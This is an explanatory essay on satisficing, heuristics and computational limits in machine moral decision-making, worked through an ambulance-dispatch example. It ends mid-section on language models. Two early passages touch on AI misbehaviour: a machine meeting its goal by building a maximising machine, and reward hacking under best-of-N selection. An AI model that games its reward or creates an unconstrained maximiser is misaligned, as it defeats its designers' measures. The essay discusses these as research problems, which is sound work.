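Some AI researchers want machines to stop short of the maximum because the measure of success may be wrong. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a machine that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Giving the machine an aspiration level may not solve this problem, since it could reach that level by building another machine that maximises.

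The post summarises the researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for a "quantilizer". This machine starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action and might reflect how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction of the distribution, such as the top 10%.

Suppose one action in 10,000 in the base distribution causes a serious harm that the utility function overlooks. These harmful actions can make up at most one in 1,000 of the top 10% of actions, and at most one in 100 of the top 1%. A maximising machine would choose a harmful action every time if that action had the highest score. In general, picking at random from the top fraction *q* multiplies the expected harm from such actions by at most 1/*q*.

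A quantilizer therefore doesn't need a list of everything that could go wrong, but it does need a base distribution in which serious harm is rare. *When to use quantilization* explains the underlying assumption that designers may forget to penalise some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and how a designer would estimate its expected error and choose an acceptable risk. If the base risk is *c* and the acceptable risk is *r*, the fraction *q* should be at least *c*/*r*, so an error in estimating *c* causes an error in *q*.

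The dispatch system could use past dispatchers' decisions as its base distribution. If they broke a promise in 5% of similar cases, half of the top 10% of decisions would send the ambulance to B and half would send it to A. The system would choose each with probability ½, even though it had calculated that B was the better option.

MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers perform badly in repeated games. The guarantee also weakens if a harmful plan takes several steps. A machine that picks from the top 10% can make each step up to 10 times as likely, and a three-step plan up to 1,000 times as likely.

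A similar problem arises with language models. In "best-of-N" selection, a model writes N answers and a reward model, a program that scores answers, picks the one with the highest score. The language model supplies the base distribution, and selection can make any answer at most N times as likely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, as selection becomes stronger, the true quality of the chosen answers typically rises and then falls. To stop near the peak, a developer needs evidence of quality that doesn't come from the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) examines the case where the scores are accurate only for answers typical of the model. Its method lowers the scores of unusual answers, so the machine must be able to recognise them.

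Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an aspiration-based agent, which aims for a range of acceptable expected results, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. The agent needs a model that gives the probability of every result of every action, and it must know which expected results are achievable. For a single quantity, it calculates the plans with the lowest and highest expected totals, so it has to work out how to maximise the quantity even though it doesn't aim to.

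The agent can choose between actions at random to bring the expected result into the range. If the dispatch system sends the ambulance to A with probability *t*, A's chance of survival is 0.80 + 0.10 × *t* and B's is 0.80 − 0.20 × *t*. If each patient must have at least a 0.75 chance, *t* can be anything up to 0.25, so the system could hold a lottery that gives A a one-in-four chance of getting the ambulance. If the minimum is 0.85, no value of *t* works for both patients. The system can determine this from the achievable range, and it must then lower the minimum or find another ambulance.

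## When does ignoring information improve a decision?

A satisficing machine needs less information because it examines fewer options, while a machine that uses a heuristic examines fewer facts about each option. Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can be more accurate than a calculation that uses all the available data, even if gathering and processing the data took no effort. The usual explanation of heuristics, by contrast, is that people accept a less accurate answer to save effort. Gigerenzer applies his argument to moral behaviour and denies that maximising can define, in general, how people ought to behave.

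Gigerenzer's argument starts from a distinction made by Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. In a small world, such as a lottery, the agent knows every option, consequence and probability. In what Gigerenzer calls a large world, the agent lacks some of this knowledge. Savage warned against routinely maximising expected utility outside small worlds. Blaise Pascal had done so in the 17th century, when he used the mathematics of gambling to argue that it is prudent to believe in God. He could not supply the probabilities, and atheists have since used other figures to reach the opposite conclusion.

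The table in the ambulance case describes a small world, but a real service works in a large one, where a caller may misdescribe the symptoms or the second ambulance may break down.

### Take-the-best, equal division and trees

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as size or danger. It relies on yes-or-no facts called cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, break it into three steps:

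1. Look up the cues one at a time, in order of validity.
2. Stop at the first cue that is true of one thing and false of the other.
3. Infer that the thing with the positive cue ranks higher, and ignore all the remaining cues.

A cue's validity is the proportion of correct answers among the pairs it distinguishes. If exactly one patient was unresponsive in each of 100 pairs of past patients, and that patient was the sicker one in 80 pairs, the validity of "unresponsive" is 0.8.

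Suppose a dispatcher must choose between an unresponsive patient and a 70-year-old with chest pain, using the cues "unresponsive", "chest pain" and "over 65", in that order. Take-the-best selects the unresponsive patient after checking only the first cue. Tallying, which counts the cues and weights them equally, selects the 70-year-old, who has two cues to the other patient's one. The designer needs records of past cases to order the cues for take-the-best.

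Equal division, or 1/N, gives each of N recipients the same share, so it requires only the number of recipients. Gigerenzer gives the example of parents who want their children to receive equal time over childhood, and so divide their time equally every day. With two children, each receives the same total, but with three, the middle child gets less. If the children are born three years apart and each lives at home for 18 years, the eldest and the youngest each have three years alone with the parents and receive the equivalent of 8.5 years of full attention. The middle child is never alone with them and receives 7.

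The designer must also decide what counts as a recipient, since dividing something equally among households can give people unequal shares. An ambulance can't be divided, but a coin toss would give A and B equal chances of getting it. The expected number of survivors would then be 1.55, halfway between the expected numbers for the two options.

In a fast-and-frugal tree, one answer to each question leads straight to a decision, except at the last question, where both answers do. A tree with three questions has four exits, whereas a tree that asked all three questions in every case would have eight. The designer chooses the order of the questions and, for each question but the last, which answer ends the search. Three questions allow six orders and four patterns of exits, so there are 24 possible trees.

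A computer can also choose the tree. The method in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability* (2025) creates two candidate trees at each step, one that continues when a condition is met and one that continues when it isn't. It then keeps the finished tree that scores best on the designer's objective.

### Why a simpler rule can make smaller errors

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of heuristics with a standard result from statistics. Suppose a machine learns from a sample of past cases to predict a quantity, such as how long a patient will survive. A different sample would have led to a somewhat different prediction. Let *f* be the true underlying value, *g* the machine's prediction, *m* the average prediction over all possible samples of that size, and *e* random noise that averages zero. The machine's error is then

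*f* + *e* − *g* = (*f* − *m*) + (*m* − *g*) + *e*

Now square both sides and average over all samples. The cross terms disappear, because *m* − *g* and *e* both average zero and are independent of each other. This leaves

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is *f* − *m*, the error that remains after averaging over samples. Variance is the average of (*m* − *g*)², which measures how much the prediction depends on the sample. Noise is the average of *e*², which no method can remove.

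Ignoring information tends to increase bias and reduce variance. Suppose a heuristic has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, because it estimates nothing from the sample. A more complex model has no bias but a variance of 40/*n*, where *n* is the number of past cases in the sample. The table also includes a method that averages the two predictions. It leaves out noise, which is the same for every method.

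| Past cases | Heuristic | Unbiased model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |

The heuristic is more accurate than the unbiased model until *n* exceeds 10. If its squared bias were only 0.1, it would be more accurate until *n* exceeded 400, so a good heuristic can remain the better choice even with hundreds of cases. But with five or ten cases, averaging the two predictions is more accurate than using either alone. A machine with little data should therefore limit its reliance on a complex model, but it may not have to ignore the model completely.

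Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the problem with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 observations. More complex curves matched the sample more closely, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) predicted new observations best. Simpler curves missed part of the seasonal pattern, and more complex ones matched accidental features of the sample.

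They also report a comparison on 20 real datasets, with tasks such as judging which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue, fit the known cases best. On new cases, tallying and take-the-best were both more accurate on average. Take-the-best looked up only 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other methods.

Much of take-the-best's success here comes from ignoring the overlap between cues, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. But in one artificial environment where the cues were unrelated to each other, a version that took account of overlap was more accurate, even though ordinary take-the-best had no bias.

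### Would an investor need 500 years of data?

Gigerenzer's best-known example is about investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of choosing investments with the highest expected return for a given risk, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. Equal division requires no estimates, whereas using his method with 50 assets requires estimates of 50 expected returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances, which measure how the assets' returns move together.

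In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 optimising models on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better than equal division on new data. Using figures from the US stock market, they calculated that the optimising methods would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Gigerenzer's figure of 500 years comes from the 50-asset estimate.

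Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, obtained a similar number from theory. They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation. Let *S* be the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio and *d* the fraction of it that equal division achieves. With *N* assets and *T* months of data, the standard optimising method wins only if

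*N*/*T* < (1 − *d*²) / (1 + *d*²/*S*²)

With *S* at about 0.144 and *d* at 0.85, 50 assets require about 6,410 months. The answer depends heavily on *d*. If equal division achieved only half of the best possible ratio, the same formula would give about 870 months, or 72 years. The 500-year figure therefore applies to a market in which equal division is close to the best choice.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that equal division won in DeMiguel and colleagues' study because the optimising models estimated returns from short samples of recent data. In one of its examples, repeated in Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, the return on large US shares over the 60 months to February 2009 was −5.66%, and no sensible investor would have held shares while expecting that to continue. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimised portfolios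 usually beat equal division when they used longer records, or even invented but plausible expectations. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that optimising also benefits investors with a modest ability to forecast returns.

Collins also describes research that attributes most of the reported success of optimising to data snooping, such as testing many methods and publishing only the successes. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original study and concluded that equal division was still a difficult benchmark to beat. According to *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), moving towards equal weights helps most over short horizons, where estimates are noisiest, and optimised weights can compete better over longer ones. Yuan and Zhou found that combining equal division with an optimising method beats equal division alone when there are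 few assets relative to the amount of data.

Collins used to cite the 500-year figure himself but has decided to stop. He still thinks equal division can be a sound rule. His view is a fair reading of the evidence, since equal division is hard to beat but the amount of data needed to beat it varies widely.

### A single question for the dispatch system

Suppose the dispatch system uses a decision tree with one question: is the person unresponsive? If so, that person gets the free ambulance. If not, the system serves callers in order. B is unresponsive, so B gets the ambulance. The expected number of survivors is 1.60, the same as when the system used seven figures to count survivors.

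The system will make several kinds of error. In 60% of cases like this one, B has only fainted, and the system needlessly lowers A's chance of survival by 0.10. It overlooks people who are awake but in great danger, so it would send the ambulance to B even if A had more to lose by waiting. It also breaks the promise to A without taking it into account. If both people are unresponsive, the system can't use the question to choose between them.

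The tree can still do better than a calculation if the service has few records. Suppose the service estimates the probability of cardiac arrest from four earlier unresponsive patients. If the true probability is 0.4, there is a 13% chance that none of the four was in cardiac arrest. The service would then estimate the probability as 0 and send the ambulance to A, which saves 0.10 fewer expected lives. With 24 earlier patients, the chance of wrongly sending the ambulance to A falls to about 1%. The tree never makes this mistake because its designer fixed the response to an unresponsive patient in advance.

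In a place where only 10% of unresponsive people were in cardiac arrest, the tree would make the wrong choice every time and lose 0.05 expected lives. A service that estimated the probability from four earlier patients would have a 66% chance of choosing correctly, and one that used 24 would have a 91% chance. So the designer of the tree must have good reason to think that the probability of cardiac arrest is above 20%.

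### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

*LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a small moral machine, a robot vacuum cleaner that uses a decision tree. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up beetles and spiders along with the crumbs. Bendel's design first checks whether something is in its path, then whether it is an animal, and then how big it is. If the animal is small enough to be sucked up, as a ladybird is, the robot must stop and, if necessary, tell the user. A cat is too large to be in danger.

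The robot needs good sensors to recognise a ladybird, but it doesn't need to estimate how much the ladybird can suffer or weigh its life against a clean floor. Bendel proposes combining a colour sensor, a program that detects the pattern of spots and an image-recognition system that identifies the whole animal. The image recognition is needed because a piece of pizza may have the same colour and spots. Most of the information is therefore used to recognise the ladybird, which a person could do at a glance.

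Bendel notes the moral, economic or safety reasons for each branch of the tree. He calls the moral assumptions crude and doesn't expect everyone to share them. A customer who wants the robot to remove spiders could buy one with a different tree. When Bendel wrote, the prototype was still a proposed student project, so he had no figures for how often the robot would mistake a beetle for a crumb.

### Do very large datasets remove the advantage?

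In the example with a variance of 40/*n*, the complex model predicts much better than the heuristic once it has enough data. After 1,000 cases, its variance is 0.04, while the heuristic's squared bias is still 4. Some tests on real data show the same pattern. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) compares a version of take-the-best with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The heuristic was more accurate on three datasets. On the fourth, which had many more cases, regression was more accurate at every sample size except the smallest.

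In other tests, the size of the dataset matters less. Many managers use a "hiatus" rule, which classifies customers as inactive if they haven't bought anything for a set period, such as nine months. In a comparison described in the Behavioral Economics Guide (2016), the rule was right about 77% of an airline's customers and 83% of a clothing retailer's, compared with 74% and 75% for a complex statistical model, and the two tied for a CD seller. *Prediction with Smart Data* extends the comparison to 60 datasets from business, weather, sport and medicine. The hiatus rule beat machine-learning methods in many of them, and giving those methods more variables didn't help. The study attributes this mainly to one dominant cue, the time since the last event, and less to small samples. When one cue carries nearly all the useful information, ignoring the others causes little bias, so more data brings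 little improvement.

A large dataset can also lead a machine to make bad predictions when conditions change. Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate how common flu was. Gigerenzer reports that its average error was 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for a rule that used only the most recent observation.

A dataset may also contain few cases like the one being decided. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a caller have more than a million combinations, so a service with records of a million calls averages about one call per combination. To use the records, the machine must assume that some differences between callers don't matter, which means ignoring information.

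Simple rules have also done well in some larger tests. In *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* (2018), Chen, Fu and colleagues found that fast-and-frugal trees of five lines or fewer predicted software defects better than the leading methods of a few years earlier. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) cites a comparison of 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 datasets, in which simpler models outperformed more complex ones. The researchers who ran the comparison thought that combining simple and complex models might work best.

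But these tests involve problems that a few variables can describe. No short list of cues can match a large neural network at recognising objects in photographs, and such networks can predict well even when they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. Designers can also combine the two methods, as in Bendel's robot, which uses image recognition to answer a question in a simple decision tree.

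### Is getting closer to the optimum always better?

Reaching an optimum usually requires several conditions to hold at once. If one of them can't hold, meeting more of the others may make the result worse. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out this idea in 1956 as the theory of the second best. Gigerenzer uses it against the view that machines should get as close as possible to an optimum they can't find.

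In the ambulance case, correcting only one of two errors can lead the system to a worse choice, even though its information is more accurate. Serving A first raises A's chance of survival by 0.10, and serving B first raises B's by an average of 0.20. Suppose faulty records make both gains look three times as large, so the system compares 0.30 with 0.60 and correctly sends the ambulance to B. If an engineer then corrects only B's figure, the system compares 0.30 with 0.20 and sends the ambulance to A, which saves 0.10 fewer lives on average.

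Designers should therefore test the whole system after improving one part of it. But the theory doesn't show that a heuristic would do better, since removing information can also make a decision worse. It also doesn't refute maximising as a criterion of rightness, because we can call the engineer's correction harmful only by comparing the expected number of survivors before and after it.

### Moral rules outside their usual setting

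The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more worried about the errors that simple moral rules cause. In *Moral Heuristics and Risk* (2010), he argues that much of everyday morality consists of intuitive rules that work well for certain problems. People make mistakes when they treat these rules as universal principles and apply them where the reasons for them no longer hold.

One of Sunstein's examples is an experiment in which participants chose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, the driver of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. The driver of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash and a further 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two-thirds chose the first car, although its risk of death was almost twice as high. When the researchers offered risks of 2% and 1.01% without mentioning airbags, people preferred the lower one. Sunstein suggests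 that those who chose the first car were following a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust. This rule makes sense for a babysitter who neglects a child, but not for an airbag, which can't betray anyone.

The example doesn't contradict Gigerenzer, who also thinks that a rule's success depends on where people use it. The participants knew all the relevant probabilities, and he accepts that calculation can find the best option in such a small world. Sunstein accepts that simple moral rules may produce better results overall than judging each case separately, because people who judge case by case may make more mistakes, often in their own favour.

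He also admits that moral errors are harder to show than factual ones. Researchers can look up which of two cities is larger, but they have no comparable record to check whether the dispatch system should have broken its promise.

Gigerenzer offers a theory of how people behave, which can help them achieve goals they already have, but he says it doesn't tell them what their moral goals should be. For example, about 12% of Germans had signed an organ donor card, while 99.9% of Austrians were potential donors. He explains the difference by a heuristic that people in both countries follow: if there is a default, do nothing about it. German law treated people as donors only if they opted in, while Austrian law treated them as donors unless they opted out. In the Netherlands, which had an opt-in system like Germany's, a campaign of 12 million letters had almost no effect. A government that wants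 more donors could therefore change the default, but the theory doesn't establish whether anyone ought to be a donor.

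## How do limits on computing time change the comparison?

A machine can have every fact it needs and still take too long to work out what to do. Computer scientists study this by counting the steps a program takes and measuring how fast that number grows as the input gets larger. They count steps instead of seconds because a faster computer shortens each step but doesn't reduce their number.

Suppose a health service is preparing for a heatwave and has a list of possible measures, such as opening a cool room or calling in extra staff. If the good each measure does doesn't depend on the others, a machine can judge the measures one at a time. But they may interact. For example, extra staff are more useful if they have a cool room to work in. If the value of each combination can be unrelated to the values of the others, the machine has to examine every combination, and each additional measure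 doubles the number of combinations.

| Measures | Combinations | Time at a billion combinations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A computer that was 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more measures in the same time.

A problem is usually called tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. A problem with many options can still be tractable. For example, if the value of a plan for pairing ambulances with callers is just the sum of the values of its pairs, a procedure called the Hungarian method finds the best plan without comparing them all. With 20 ambulances and 20 callers, it takes only about eight times as many steps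 as with ten of each, although there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible plans. The method no longer works if the pairs affect each other, for instance because two ambulances would need the same narrow bridge.

### Are rules quicker to check than consequences?

Stenseke and Balkenius point out in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that research on this question seems to conflict. C. J. Reynolds found in 2005 that evaluating an action takes exponential time in the worst case, whether the machine judges it by its consequences or by duties. Lindner and colleagues, however, found a large difference between the two approaches when they analysed their planning program. Checking a plan for bad actions takes time proportional to the plan's length, while checking that a plan leads to the best possible result is far harder.

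The proofs place each check in a complexity class, a family of problems that need similar resources. For a problem in the class co-NP, someone who has the right evidence can always confirm a "no" quickly. For example, naming the actions that the machine should have left out is enough to show that a plan violates the do-no-harm principle. Finding those actions may mean trying every combination, and 20 actions have about a million combinations. A problem in PSPACE needs only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time. The "complete" problems are the hardest in their class.

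| Principle | What the program compares the plan with | Difficulty of the check |
|---|---|---|
| No bad actions | Nothing; it reads each action's value | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | The same plan with any of its actions left out | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | The same plan with the harm removed from any of its actions | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same as for no harm as a means | co-NP-complete |
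| Best final result | Every situation the machine could have brought about | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | Every plan that might have prevented a harm | PSPACE-complete |

The last row is a rule from Isaac Asimov's fiction, under which a robot must neither cause harm nor fail to prevent it. In both trolley cases it forbids every plan, because the robot could have saved whoever dies by acting differently. This rule is as hard to check as utilitarianism, so rules are not always quick to check.

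The proof for the best final result converts any planning puzzle, such as whether a robot can stack some boxes in a certain order, into a moral question. It adds two buttons worth 1 each, one that always works and one that works only after the robot has solved the puzzle. The moral question is whether pressing the first button alone gives the best possible result. It does only if the puzzle has no solution, since otherwise the robot could solve it and press both buttons for a total of 2. A machine that could answer the moral question quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

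A satisficing machine can avoid the puzzle if its aspiration level is low enough. At a level of 1 it presses the first button and stops, but at a level of 2 it has to solve the puzzle or show that there is no solution.

The quick check for bad actions relies on the designer to label each action with a number, and the program only looks for negative ones. Lindner and colleagues don't require this number to match the action's effects, so a designer could label an action as neutral even if it always killed someone. If the program had to work out the labels itself, the check could take much longer. For example, if an action counts as bad when the machine could have prevented the resulting harm by doing something else, labelling it is as hard as applying Asimov's law.

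Labels are only part of the explanation, because the utilitarian check relies on them too and is still slow. It compares the plan with everything else the machine could have achieved. If the machine has a short list of options with known results, as in the ambulance case, it can find the best one in a single pass.

The advantage of rules also shrinks if the machine must find a plan rather than check one. It can delete the forbidden actions from its list, but working out whether the remaining actions can achieve its goal is again PSPACE-complete. Reynolds's result and the one for labelled plans can therefore both be true. How long a moral check takes depends on the type of theory, what the machine already has and what it must compare.

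### Where else does the difficulty come from?

A machine can use a Bayesian network when the effects of its actions are uncertain. The network is a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and each effect has a probability given its causes. For example, a dispatch system could use one to estimate the probability of cardiac arrest from a caller's answers. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing a good approximation is also NP-hard.

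These results are for networks in general, but many useful networks have simple shapes. If 20 yes-or-no events form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, the calculation takes about 80 steps, even though the events have over a million possible combinations.

Planning over time adds to the difficulty when the machine can't observe the whole situation. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is then PSPACE-complete. If there is no limit to how far ahead the consequences count, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case, however long it runs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis later studied a problem like assigning nurses on a hospital ward with fewer nurses than patients, where patients' conditions change whether or not a nurse is watching. Finding the best assignment is PSPACE-hard even if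 every change is predictable, and so is finding one close to the best.

A machine may also have to account for other people's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every game with a finite number of players and options has one, but finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even for two players. A shared signal can help. For example, a traffic light tells one driver to go and another to stop, and neither gains by disobeying. A computer can find this kind of arrangement in polynomial time from a full table of everyone's payoffs. But the table can be large. Ten drivers with two choices each have 1,024 combinations of choices, and the table must include every driver's payoff for each combination.

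Even a machine that only reasons from written rules may face an intractable problem, depending on the language of the rules. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide whether any given statement in first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is the standard logic for statements such as "every caller has an ambulance". Guido Governatori and colleagues designed a language for obligations and permissions in which reasoning takes polynomial time, but it can express only simple facts, their negations, and whether they are obligatory or permitted. Making a moral rule book quicker to apply may therefore mean leaving out distinctions the designer cares about.

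### Is a perfect moral machine impossible?

These results suggest that a perfect machine is impossible, if "perfect" means finding the best option in every possible case within polynomial time. Part of the argument depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers it can confirm in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved it.

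If P equalled NP, the co-NP-complete checks for do-no-harm and double effect would take only polynomial time. The PSPACE-complete checks might still take longer, because their intractability depends on the weaker conjecture that P and PSPACE differ, which is also unproved. Other results don't depend on either conjecture. Mathematicians proved in 1965 that some problems need exponential time, and undecidable problems would remain undecidable even if P equalled NP. Planning perfectly for an unlimited future with incomplete observations is one of these undecidable problems, so a perfect planner for it is impossible.

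The results also assume that future computers will not be much better than today's at these problems. Quantum computers can do a few tasks, such as factoring large numbers, much faster than any known conventional method can, but nobody has shown that they can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

These are worst-case results, which is the more important limitation for a designer. They show that no method is quick for every possible input, but not how hard the cases in a particular service are. A polynomial method can also be too slow if its number of steps grows with the hundredth power of the input's size. To choose between procedures for a service with many callers, the designer would need to know how many options the system will face, how they interact and how many seconds it has to decide.

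### Rules as stored calculations

A machine can also do the slow work in advance and store the answer. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this idea with a simulation of ten situations, each offering several actions. Every action had a fixed value, set at random between −40 and +40, which the program could learn only by trying the action. They ran three programs for 300 decisions each:

- **ConsExplore** tries every action in a situation once. After that, whenever the situation recurs, it compares all the values it has recorded and picks the highest.
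- **ConsExploit** repeats an action with a positive value as soon as it finds one, and tries something new only if it has none.
- **ConsExploreDeo** starts like ConsExplore, but once it has found the best action, it stores a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" and follows it from then on.

ConsExplore, ConsExploit and ConsExploreDeo all began to stabilize after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but found only satisfactory actions, not the best ones. ConsExploreDeo reached the best values in about one-twentieth as many steps as ConsExplore, because looking up a stored rule takes fewer steps than repeating the same comparison every time.

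The stored rules are good only because the program first tried every action. If all values from −40 to +40 are equally likely, about half the actions do harm. In a situation with ten actions, the worst would on average have a value of about −33, and the program would have to perform it once. Stenseke and Balkenius accept that such exploration is suitable only if no action can have devastating results.

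In real situations, the same choice can also lead to different results. Suppose the dispatch system met the ambulance case twice, served A first once and B first once, and stored whichever choice saved more people. Serving B first would save more people with probability 0.31, serving A first would save more with probability 0.21, and the two would tie with probability 0.48. The system would need to try each option about 180 times to have a 95% chance of identifying the better one. Since serving A first saves 0.10 fewer people on average, the trials of that option would lead to about 18 more deaths than serving B first each time.

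A designer can avoid experimenting on patients by learning a rule from records of past cases. The theory of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 gives an estimate of how many cases are enough. Suppose the designer is considering *N* possible rules, one of which is always right, and picks one that fits all the recorded cases. The probability is at least 1 − *δ* that this rule will be wrong in no more than a fraction *ε* of new cases, if the number of records is at least

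(1/*ε*) × ln(*N*/*δ*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the records must be a random sample of the kind of case the machine will meet. About 1.9 billion fast-and-frugal trees use the same ten questions, and 244 records are enough to choose among them with an error of at most 10% and 95% confidence. If the designer allows every possible rule based on ten yes-or-no facts, the formula gives 7,128 records. A simple form of rule can therefore reduce the data needed as well as the time for each decision, but only if some rule of that form is right. Finding the rule that fits the records can also be slow, and for some forms of rule it is NP-hard.

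A stored rule can also become outdated or be wrong for a particular case. In *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, Danks proposes that people with limited time and knowledge should follow maxims, which are principles that approximate the right act in many situations but are set aside in precisely described circumstances. Danks intends this approach to be more flexible than most forms of rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best results. Danks also offers it as a description of how people behave, and notes that different criteria of rightness may lead to different maxims.

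In the ambulance case, a maxim could be "Serve an unresponsive patient first, unless waiting would lower the other patient's chance of survival by more than 0.20." The figure is B's average gain from being served first. If A would lose 0.30 by waiting, the exception would apply and the system would correctly send the ambulance to A. The system needs an estimate of A's loss, which the simple rule didn't use, but it doesn't have to recalculate expected survivors. But the designer would have to change the figure if cardiac arrest became more or less common among unresponsive patients.

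### Should a machine look further ahead or at more people?

A machine with too little time for the full calculation can shorten it in different ways. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, distinguish the breadth of a moral calculation from its depth. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people or groups that the machine represents separately plus the number of connections between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of time steps over which it works out the consequences. They propose the cost formula

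Cost = *αb* + *βbHᵖ*

The first part is the computing time needed to represent the people and their connections, and the second is the time needed to follow the consequences. The constants *α* and *β* are positive, and *p* is at least 1. When total computing time is fixed, a machine that includes more people can't follow the consequences as far into the future.

The example is a content moderation system for a network of five users. Two are extremists, two are moderates, and the fifth, the connector, is the only link between the two pairs. The system can sanction any of them at the start. A sanction immediately makes a user less polarised and less influential, but it also causes resentment, which fades slowly and makes that user more polarised later. Each option's score adds up polarisation and disagreement over time, so scores closer to zero are better.

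| Depth | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

When the system looks two steps ahead, it sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops polarisation from reaching the moderates. When it looks ten steps ahead, it also takes account of the connector's lasting resentment and sanctions only the extremists. Over an unlimited period, this is the better choice by about 0.32. In runs of the same model at the depths in between, the decision changes at seven steps, so looking six steps ahead instead of two would use more computing time without improving the choice.

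Too little breadth can cause the same mistake. If the system treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it must sanction all of them or none, so it can't choose the best option however far it looks ahead. A better grouping puts the two extremists together and the two moderates together but leaves the connector separate. This loses nothing, because the members of each pair start out the same and have the same connections.

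The formula shows how much a good grouping can help. Suppose *α*, *β* and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 55. The table counts only connections between different groups, and the system chooses among the same three options where its grouping allows.

| Grouping | Breadth | Greatest depth | Users the system sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five users separate | 11 | 4 | Extremists and connector |
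| Extremists; connector; moderates | 5 | 10 | Extremists only |
| Extremists with connector; moderates | 3 | 17 | Extremists and connector |

The system does best with the middle grouping, which is less detailed than the first and lets it look less far ahead than the third. But the designer has to know to keep the connector separate, and learning this may require studying the whole network first.

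In the example, Kanwal and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly how polarisation and resentment spread, so that they can isolate the errors that come from limited computation. In practice, forecasts usually become less reliable the further ahead they go, so greater depth may not lead to a better choice. The formula for the computation required also leaves out the number of possible plans the machine has to compare. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that this number can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, as it does in the heatwave example when the measures interact.

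They then describe ethical theories as different ways of using limited computing time. A utilitarian agent considers many people and looks a moderate distance ahead. A contractualist agent, which asks whether each person could reasonably object to an act, considers fewer people but follows the consequences for them further. An agent following virtue ethics relies on habits it has already learned and doesn't look ahead at the moment of choice. They call this description "deliberately schematic", and it leaves out much of each theory's content. A utilitarian criterion, for example, sets no limit on how far ahead consequences count.

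In this model, a deontological machine saves time by excluding forbidden plans before comparing the rest. It saves the most time when it considers few people over a short period. As it includes more people and looks further ahead, a plan can violate a rule in more ways, and eventually there may be no permitted plan left.

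## Do language models notice which facts matter and ask for missing ones?

The designer of each of the four procedures decides in advance what information it will need. The one-question decision tree checks whether a person is unresponsive, and the promise-keeping system checks one entry in the call log. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no preset list of required facts. It receives a description in ordinary words and can answer no matter what the description leaves out, so it has to identify which facts matter and which of those are missing.

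Suppose a language model reads a transcript of the call about B. The caller says that B is unresponsive, that B skipped breakfast and that a neighbour's dog is barking. To use this well, the model needs three abilities:

- **Finding relevant facts:** it should use the first two details and disregard the dog.
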